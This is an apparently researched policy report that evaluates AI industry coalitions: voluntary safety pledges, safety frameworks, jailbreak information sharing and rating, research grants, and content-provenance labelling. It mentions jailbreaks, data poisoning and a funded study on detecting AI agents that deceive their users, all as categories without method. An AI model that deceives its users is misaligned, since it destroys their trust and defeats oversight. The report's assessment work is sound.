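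The same pattern would appear if the companies that founded the Forum were already the most committed. A researcher could partly test this by applying the 30 indicators to what Amazon and Meta had published before they joined in May 2024. If Amazon's and Meta's scores rose afterwards by much more than those of IBM or Nvidia over the same months, the Forum would deserve some credit. Wang and colleagues have already done much of the work and released their sources and search scripts.

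The Forum's record looks weaker in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The five Forum members it included finished in the middle. IBM, which is not a member, scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to a summary reposted by Writing Partners, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025 among the six companies that the index has scored every year. Both were Forum members for much of that time, so membership didn't prevent the decline. However, the index also covers matters outside the Forum's main concerns, such as what data a company used for training.

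Judging by public documents, Forum members kept the White House pledge better than other companies did. It is unknown how much of that difference existed before they joined the Forum.

### The Seoul commitments

The White House pledge let companies decide how to show that they had kept it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later, included a promise that is much easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the deadline as the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

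The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The table compares the 20 signatories against these requirements, using METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Requirement | Companies that met it by December 2025 |
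|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 20 |
| Published a safety framework | 12 |
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Set thresholds and gave conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |

The six companies in the last row are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Abu Dhabi-based G42. METR checked whether each element was present, not whether it was strict, so even these six companies' frameworks might rarely stop anything.

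Sources differ on how many companies published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories, while others count six. The two extra companies are probably IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document covers severe risks in the way the pledge requires.

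Publishing a framework on time didn't necessarily satisfy the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded just after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not met all of the pledge's terms. Its examples included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents, though xAI's was only a draft.

The dates when companies published their safety frameworks are some of the best evidence that a joint pledge can change what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul commitments can't have caused those. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the pledge's deadline. Four rivals are unlikely to have chosen the same month by chance. The European Union's legal duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, so they are a weaker explanation. These companies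 might well have published frameworks eventually, but the pledge seems to have led them to publish sooner.

Later updates are harder to credit to the pledge, because laws in the European Union and California now refer to such frameworks too.

Frameworks are useful only if they commit a company to something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave less credit for wording such as "may consider" than for a firm promise. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

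A company could fairly object that nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules, and Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational. But they calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion from its competitors, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores. A more awkward problem is that SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers worked, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

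Forum members did better here as well. All six published frameworks, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. The members' frameworks averaged 24% on SaferAI's criteria, while the other signatories' frameworks averaged 14%. As with the earlier comparison, membership may not be the cause of the difference.

Some companies failed to follow what they had published. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests also exceeded specific thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published the following month, no longer included those thresholds. Google published documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

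Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. A company can therefore comply with its framework by weakening it, and an evaluator who reads only the latest version will miss the change.

### The elections accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies signed a narrower pledge, an accord against AI-made content that could deceive voters in that year's elections. According to the Munich Security Conference (2024), they promised to work together on tools for detecting such content and limiting its spread, to support public education and to be transparent about their efforts. The accord started with 20 signatories and ended with 27, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok.

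Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had seen too little concrete action. That was early to judge a promise covering the whole year, though several countries had already voted.

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed what the companies said they had done and concluded in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that voluntary commitments could not replace enforceable rules and outside oversight.

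The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) describes an independent review of evidence supplied by the companies. Reviewers rated how substantial and complete each company's account was, using its written responses and the pages it linked to. They assumed that the companies were telling the truth and did not check the claims against other sources. Scores would therefore be too high for companies that exaggerated and too low for those that did good work but described it badly.

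The review also couldn't establish whether voters saw less deceptive content, because the accord didn't require anyone to estimate how much of it there was. The accord's commitments were the same for companies with very different powers. OpenAI, for example, can stop its models from making a fake video of a candidate but can't remove one from TikTok.

### Measurements from 2026

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), published in April, covers what companies disclose about the effects of their models after release. It draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to measure how far 13 developers follow practices that the Partnership recommends, not whether they kept a joint pledge. Smith (2026) lists the developers, which include OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

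The Partnership compared a group of "practice leaders" with everyone else. Since 2025, the leaders had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, and moderate progress in supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing users' feedback. The rest had made limited progress in reporting incidents. The Partnership's summary gives conflicting ratings for the rest on sharing usage information, "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

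The public now knows more about what people use AI for and which jobs it might affect, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material, but outsiders can't tell how often people misuse models in most other ways. Companies also collect more feedback about security than about broader safety problems.

The Partnership knows these practices well because it helped develop them, but that is also a reason to treat its assessment with caution. It gets about half its revenue from companies, including some of those it assessed. Its summary ratings divide companies into two groups, which makes it hard to see which company is holding the others back.

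The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies by name. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The Institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

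| Company | Overall score | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed and published a framework |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed and published a framework |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed and published a framework |
| Meta | 1.32 | Signed and published a framework |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | Signed but published no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | Signed and published a framework |
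| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Signed but published no framework |

Z.ai and Mistral were more than a year late with a document they had promised to publish. xAI kept that promise but scored lower overall than Alibaba Cloud, which had never made the promise. Reviewers gave xAI a D for its framework, just above Alibaba Cloud's D-, and found nothing in the framework that connected thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. xAI fell behind mainly on current harms, where it failed and Alibaba Cloud got a C-. Reviewers cited reports that people had used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children.

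The reviewers' main complaint about the leading companies was that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. A company leads the index by being ahead of the others, so it can keep its place while its promises get weaker.

The index has flaws as a measure of whether companies kept their pledges. Only three of its 37 indicators concern commitments that companies make jointly, so the overall score mostly reflects other things, such as how a model performs on safety tests and whether employees can report problems. Reviewers also gave companies without a framework a little credit for signing relevant commitments, so Z.ai, which broke its commitment, scored slightly higher than it would have if it had never signed.

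The Future of Life Institute also has its own views about what companies should do. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. A careful company could decline to do either. But these are two of ten indicators in one of the six areas, and reviewers could ignore them because the Institute set no fixed weights. Removing them probably would not close a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and Mistral.

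Reviewers can choose their own weights, so two of them could give the same company different grades just because they care about different things. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Comparisons with the previous edition are also uncertain because the Institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel. A company's grade could therefore fall without any change in its behaviour.

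### Compliance that outsiders can't see

Companies can reply to all these scores, with some merit, that they do more than the public can see. The White House pledge required public reporting in only one of its eight commitments. A company that explained exactly how it protects its model weights might help someone steal them, and one that shares a warning with a government may have no right to publish it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all of this and say a company could have kept its promises without leaving public evidence.

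The reply is more convincing for some promises than for others. A company can secure its model weights in secret, so a zero for weight security is only weak evidence that it did nothing. A zero for publishing a safety framework is stronger evidence, because a company can't do that in secret. A reward for reporting flaws also works poorly if the people who might find them don't know about it.

Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether secrecy explains most of the low scores. Nine of their 30 indicators, on public reporting and on rewards for outsiders, cover things that companies would normally have to do in public, so companies should have done very well on these if secrecy were the main explanation. They averaged 58% on these nine and 42% on the others, excluding watermarking, which many companies passed automatically. Private compliance may account for some of that difference,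 although the promises also differ in how hard they are to keep. It can't account for the four in ten points that companies missed on the nine public indicators, where they had little reason to hide anything.

Even weight security doesn't require complete secrecy. At least one company met each of the three indicators based on public documents, without disclosing anything that would obviously help a thief. For example, a company can state that it limits access to its weights without naming the employees who have access.

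Companies' undisclosed behaviour can also be worse than their public record suggests. Someone who had read only xAI's framework would have expected evaluation results for Grok 4. The index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented because Anthropic said so in its survey response, and the Future of Life Institute states that it could not verify companies' claims. Stelling and colleagues note that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong private practices from one with strong documents and poor follow-through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there are still no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

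A company that thinks public scores treat it unfairly can publish its own record without waiting for an auditor. Anthropic, for example, keeps a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues praised the page, but they still awarded points by their own criteria because a company's list of its good deeds doesn't prove that they happened. Sceptics can still use the list to see exactly what to check.

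## What shared information, research funds and technical standards have achieved

Some coalitions also provide members with services such as attack warnings, research grants and technical standards. For each service, an evaluator can ask what the coalition produced, who used it and what changed as a result.

### Warnings among six companies

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Information Sharing* defines vulnerabilities as flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and openings for *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological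 weapon.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, such as improving safeguards and testing models. A company would therefore break the agreement if it used what it learned about a rival model's capabilities to plan a competing product.

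The Frontier Model Forum has reported on the results twice. In February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It added that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The May brief went further and credited sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives a count, describes a case or measures an effect.

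The claim may well be true, since a company that receives a working jailbreak can try it on its own models within hours. But outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged, or how much of the exchange concerned safety rather than the copying of models. Hindustan Times reported that three members were discussing such copying through the Forum.

One outside test suggests that sharing information has not brought members' safeguards to a common standard. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), publicly documented techniques easily defeated the safeguards of a Google model in July 2026 but failed against models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap might have been wider without the agreement.

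The May brief also separates sharing from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies a government body after an event, usually because a law requires it. The Forum warns that companies would share less if sharing a problem could trigger a duty to report it. It therefore suggests that near misses and other minor events mostly belong in voluntary channels. This is a reasonable way to keep companies sharing, but the Forum has so far published no figures on near misses from its own voluntary channel, so outsiders can't use such figures to judge whether safety is improving.

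The Forum could publish much more without helping an attacker. For example, it could release these figures once a year:

- how many items members shared in each category, and how many members contributed
- how often a recipient found that its own model had the same weakness
- how often the recipient already knew about the weakness
- the median time between a warning and a fix

None of these would reveal how a jailbreak works. Because there are only six members, a breakdown by company might embarrass whichever one contributed least and make it more reluctant to take part. Publishing only totals would avoid that.

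A raw count of jailbreaks would still mean little if most were trivial. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum took a step towards solving this with a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each score runs from zero to three and that the total gives a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic might score zero for added ability, because criminals can already buy that service.

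The framework is an early version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

The scale can also mislead as a measure of progress, because it compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, which keep improving. The same jailbreak could score three in 2026 and zero in 2028. The number of critical jailbreaks might therefore fall because attackers had better tools elsewhere, even if safeguards had not become stronger. The Forum could avoid this by also scoring each jailbreak against the tools of a fixed date, as OpenAI did when it compared its models' biological help with the tools of 2021.

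### Lantern, a sharing programme with figures

Some sharing programmes publish results despite secrecy. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, has run a programme called Lantern since 2023 and reports on it every year. Lantern covers many kinds of online service and isn't mainly an AI programme, but its members face a problem similar to that of AI companies. An offender whom one company bans can move to another, just as an attacker can try the same jailbreak on several models.

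When a company finds abuse on its platform, it deals with the case and can then upload a *signal* to Lantern. The signal might be a web address, a keyword, an account name or a *hash*, which is a short code computed from a picture or video and used to help recognise copies. Other companies search their own services for matches. Lantern does not close accounts automatically, so companies have to review each match under their own rules before they act. By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled, including three financial institutions.

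The table compares the figures in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* with those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 |
| Signals with account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Companies that reported results | 10 | 26 |
| Accounts that recipients acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content that recipients acted against | 7,048 | 17,778 |
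| Web addresses that recipients removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 |

Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024 but acted against 69% fewer accounts, even though many more companies reported results. The 2025 report gives slightly different figures for the number of accounts, one of which is 31,485. Judged only by the number of signals shared, 2025 would have looked very successful.

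The most likely explanation is a change in the mix of signals. Account information, which can lead an investigator straight to an offender, fell by 87%, while web addresses and hashes made up 96% of the 2025 total. The Tech Coalition acknowledges the decline in account information and wants companies to send more recent signals, since recipients have often already dealt with older activity. The fall in web addresses is harder to interpret because most of the 2024 figure came from addresses that companies stopped their users from sharing, and the 2025 report no longer counts these separately.

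These figures are better evidence than anything the Forum has published. They count only what recipients did, not the original company's own action, and the Tech Coalition presents them as a minimum because reporting is voluntary. However, they count all reported actions taken after a signal, so Lantern's effect could be smaller than they suggest. In one Brazilian case, for example, some of Meta's signals matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. The Tech Coalition plans to record such overlaps, which would help to show how much the signals add.

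One case shows how Lantern can work, though its effect on the outcome is uncertain. Twitch shared signals that led Meta to a man who was apparently coercing boys into making sexual images of themselves. He was head coach at a children's football academy in Britain, and police later arrested him. Twitch had already reported the activity to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases, so the police might have reached him without Lantern. Meta's extra findings may still have led to an earlier arrest or a stronger case.

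In a small 2024 pilot, one company sent another the usernames of confirmed offenders, and the second company took action on 73.5% of them. This proportion is more useful than a count of signals because a rise in the number of signals can't inflate it. If Lantern published the same proportion for every type of signal, companies could see which types were worth sending.

None of the totals show how often companies punished innocent people. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that signals lose their context when they move between platforms. BSR pointed out that several companies might then wrongly ban the same person. The published totals would count each of those bans as a success. BSR also recommended looking into third-party audits and access for trusted researchers. An auditor could estimate the error rate from a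 random sample of closed accounts without publishing anyone's name.

Lantern deals with AI to some extent. In 2025, companies used it to share 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material and related services, up from 327 in 2024. The most common type was a link to a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. All of these signals came from social media companies, and the Tech Coalition hopes to involve more companies that offer AI products in 2026. The Coalition does not treat signal counts as a measure of how common a harm is, so the rise may partly reflect companies paying more attention to the problem.

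The hardest thing to measure is whether fewer children suffer abuse. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* notes that the impact of safeguards is "inherently" difficult to measure because they prevent abuse. That is true, but Lantern shows that a coalition can still publish enough for outsiders to notice when something has gone wrong.

### From a research fund to a virology test

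The founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. They announced more than $10 million in initial funding, and the Forum now describes it as a $12 million fund. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund until 2025, when the Institute announced its own closure and the Forum took over.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report*, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. Together, the two rounds distributed about $9.2 million, roughly three-quarters of the fund's total. The Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

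The second round was slow, taking about a year from the request for proposals to the grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, states that the fund had asked for proposals in late 2024. The leading companies released several new models in that time. The change of manager probably explains part of the delay.

The first round was limited in a different way, because the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. If a researcher found a dangerous ability in such a model, people would already be using it. The research could affect a model before its release only if it produced something that developers could apply to their next one.

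The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, with support from the fund, to find out whether a model could help somebody who is stuck on a practical problem in a virus laboratory. Many people can find a written procedure, but it takes experience to work out why an experiment has failed. The test has 322 questions, many with original photographs or microscope images, and covers methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons.

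In results that SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialisms, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. These results were useful to developers because they suggested that models could already supply some of the practical knowledge whose absence had been keeping novices out of the field.

Developers use the test. Anthropic reported a result in its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and xAI reported one in its model card for Grok 4 that August. OpenAI has also used virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. xAI benefited even though it doesn't belong to the Forum and had paid nothing towards the fund, but a coalition concerned with safety should welcome this kind of free riding.

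The test's effect is less clear. Anthropic ran several biological tests before it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards, and it might well have made the same decision without this one. SecureBio might also have found another donor. An evaluator could learn a lot from SecureBio's budget for the project and from developers' internal notes on how much weight they gave the score.

Scale AI's *Fortress* points out that the test is also limited because it measures what a model knows about such work, not whether its safeguards hold up against misuse. A high score shows that a developer needs strong safeguards, but not whether it has built any or whether they would withstand a jailbreak.

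The results of most of the fund's other grants are harder to trace. One paid the consultancy Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons, but the dataset was still awaiting a check for dangerous information when the Forum described it. Another paid the evaluation group Apollo Research to work on ways to detect AI agents that deceive their users. A year after each grant ends, the Forum could ask the grantee which developers have used the work and what they changed as a result. Even if only three of the 23 grants had changed a company's practice, that might be a good return on $9.2 million, since research often fails.

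### How C2PA records where a picture came from

Of all the promises in the White House pledge of 2023, companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images. The main shared standard for this comes from C2PA, which calls its records "Content Credentials". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, describe how they work. In outline:

1. A camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made the file, and editing software can add later changes.
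2. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and puts it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
4. Anyone with a checking tool can test the signature and compare the fingerprint with the file. If somebody has altered the record or the picture, the check should fail.

A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful. A photographer could stage an arrest and sign the photograph, and it would pass every check. Anyone can also copy the file without the record. A picture with no record might be a genuine photograph from an old camera or a fake whose maker removed the record. Young and colleagues acknowledge these limits even though their employer, Microsoft, helped found C2PA. They recommend combining the record with an invisible watermark, which is harder to remove and can lead a checking tool back to a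 stored copy.

Outside researchers have found more serious problems. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis, concluded that the standard did not achieve its own security goals. For example, Nikon cancelled a camera's certificate in November 2025 after somebody had used the camera to sign an AI-made image. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the cancellation. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google phone, and an approved tool displayed the false location without a warning.

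C2PA certifies products, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and involves no examination of how the product works. This resembles the early years of Responsible Care, when chemical companies graded their own progress. C2PA and Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but C2PA's April 2026 version of the standard addressed none of the remaining concerns.

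### What happens after an upload

Most people see AI-made pictures on social media, so the standard helps them only if platforms read the records and show a label. Three groups have tested this by uploading AI-made material. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) used a single video made with OpenAI's Sora. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month and repeated it in March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) used files from ten AI tools.

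| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform disclosed that the video was synthetic |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | Platforms labelled 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
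| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | Platforms labelled 36 (61%) |

Labelling seems to have improved, though the tests used different tools and platforms, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Indicator tested the same five platforms twice and found that all except Instagram had improved. The later results can't be attributed to C2PA alone. European rules requiring AI companies to put machine-readable marks on their output began to apply in August 2026, a month before the last test, and companies had known for years that the rules were coming.

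Platforms did worse at keeping the records. All eight that The Washington Post tested removed the Content Credentials from the video, so a suspicious viewer could not have checked them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to see. A year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms still stripped most of the original records from the files the researchers could download, although Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could still recognise some of those files. TikTok consistently added a record of its own label.

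Test uploads are also easier to catch than real-life fakes because most of the test files carry a mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts, using search terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified on sensitive subjects. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The true labelling rate could be quite different, because the sample is small and the researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

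### Why wide membership can bring so little benefit

C2PA has hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, which makes it one of the most successful coalitions in AI by the usual measure of adoption. But members don't have to use the standard everywhere. Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, apparently didn't add Content Credentials to images from its own AI tool.

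Members can also adopt the standard in incompatible ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, examined the March results and found that OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard. Pinterest could read OpenAI's version but not Google's. Meta marked its images with an older, simpler IPTC tag, which Instagram could read but LinkedIn could not. LinkedIn read C2PA records, which Instagram apparently did not. Many labels failed to appear even though each company could truthfully report that it marked or detected AI-made images.

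In the September test, YouTube and TikTok failed to label OpenAI files with a valid C2PA record. X labelled them, even though it had left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company. This doesn't mean that leaving helped, since X labelled a smaller share of all uploads than any other platform, but membership was clearly a poor guide to whether a platform would label a particular file.

As with shared warnings about jailbreaks, the benefit shrinks at each step. If AI tools marked 80% of the pictures they make, platforms detected 80% of the marked ones, and 80% of the resulting labels appeared where viewers would notice them, every company could claim an 80% success rate. But only 51% of AI-made pictures would reach the public with a noticeable label.

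The company that gets credit for marking a video is often not the one that has to display the mark. OpenAI described Content Credentials as an "industry standard signature" in the same month that The Washington Post found eight platforms removing them. OpenAI had attached the credentials, at least to videos from its app, but it had no control over what TikTok did with them, so no single company was responsible for whether a viewer saw the label.

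The people the public most needs protection from are the least likely to cooperate. The Decoder found that right-clicking on a Sora video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without credentials. Someone who wants to deceive voters can do that in seconds or use a tool that never adds a mark. The standard is therefore better at helping honest people prove where their material came from than at stopping deception. A newspaper could use it to show that a photograph came from its own photographer, even if no social media platform displayed the record.

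Incomplete labelling could do some harm. Some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labelling some AI-made posts made people more likely to believe misleading posts that had no label. If so, labelling a third of deepfakes would not necessarily bring a third of the benefit of labelling them all. C2PA could track the problem by uploading a fixed set of AI-made files to every member's platform each month and publishing how many received a visible label. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a similar test with 17 files and a 24-hour wait.

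## How commercial competition changes what coalitions deliver

A company that marks every video its AI makes pays for that work, but its competitors also benefit if the public learns to trust the marks. A *free rider* is a company that benefits from others' safety efforts without paying its share. Free riding can be the best choice for each member of a coalition, even though all of them are worse off if everyone does it.

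Suppose three AI companies can each save 10 by skipping a precaution. Each skipped precaution adds an expected loss of 24, which the three share equally because an accident at one would drive away customers from all three. A company that skips the precaution therefore saves 10 and bears 8 of the loss it causes. The table shows its total result, including its share of the losses its rivals cause.

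| | Neither rival skips | One rival skips | Both rivals skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes the precaution | 0 | −8 | −16 |
| The company skips it | 2 | −6 | −14 |

A company gains 2 by skipping, whatever its rivals do. If all three skip, each finishes at −14, when each could have finished at 0. A joint promise doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a company still gains 2 by breaking its promise even if it trusts its rivals to keep theirs.

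A penalty above 2 would reverse the choice. If outsiders caught only one skipped precaution in four, the penalty would have to be above 8.

The companies could also punish each other for skipping precautions. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and all of them stop taking precautions once they see a rival skip them. A company that skips them then gains 2 in the first year and loses 14 in every later year, so it does better by keeping its promise. But the threat works only if companies can see what their rivals do, and carrying it out would make everyone less safe.

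The example also assumes that the companies bear the whole loss. Suppose instead that the public bears 15 of the 24. If all three companies skip, each saves 10 and loses 9, so each is better off than if all had been careful. A coalition of companies alone would then have no financial reason to stop the practice, however much its members trusted each other. A multi-stakeholder coalition might, because some of its members speak for the public.

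### A model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan applies similar reasoning to the speed of AI development. The paper models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, which makes models more powerful. In the basic version, 5% goes to safety research, and whatever remains after both kinds of research goes to serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

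Each lab has two reasons to hurry. It prefers to get its money sooner, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of everything the industry has at stake. A lab that finishes a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

Each of the three labs has a reason to slow down, because a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about controlling AI when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. But each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest.

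Gan calculates how large a cut in risk would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For *N* labs, this cut is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the total stake. With three labs, the parts are as follows.

| Reason to hurry | Cut in risk needed for one more month of delay |
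|---|---|
| Money is worth more now than later | 0.25% |
| Rivals bear two-thirds of the danger | 0.50% |
| A lead improves the chance of the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | about 8.3% |

The percentages refer to *cumulative hazard*, which is the monthly risks added up over the race.

A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, at the level best for the three together. Only the first reason would then remain, because the labs would count all the danger and one of them would win the prize however fast they went. They would accept another month of delay for a cut of 0.25%, while a racing lab demands a cut about 33 times as large.

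| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| All three race but spend 25% on safety | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
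| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two approximate lengths come from putting the research shares into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because it calls for audits of safety controls but leaves each lab free to choose its speed. In Gan's section on the Accord, if audits pushed every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would race harder in response, but risk would still fall to 54%. If audits made safety research more productive instead, faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

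A fall from 75% to 54% is still large, slightly more than one lab would achieve by almost stopping its capability research. But the Accord sets no minimum for safety research, so it doesn't guarantee such an increase. The scenario also leaves no computing power for customers, which no real company could afford. The model allows this because it doesn't count income from customers towards a lab's payoff.

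If one lab alone slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow down only a little, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that it would get if all three labs slowed. By Gan's formulas, the slower lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%. Even if all three labs promised to slow down, the promise wouldn't last in the model, because each could gain by speeding up again.

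### How much of this rests on assumptions

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research. The 69 months is a result that depends on all of these inputs.

Changing the inputs affects the size of the results more than their direction. If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so the benefit is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the race takes 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months.

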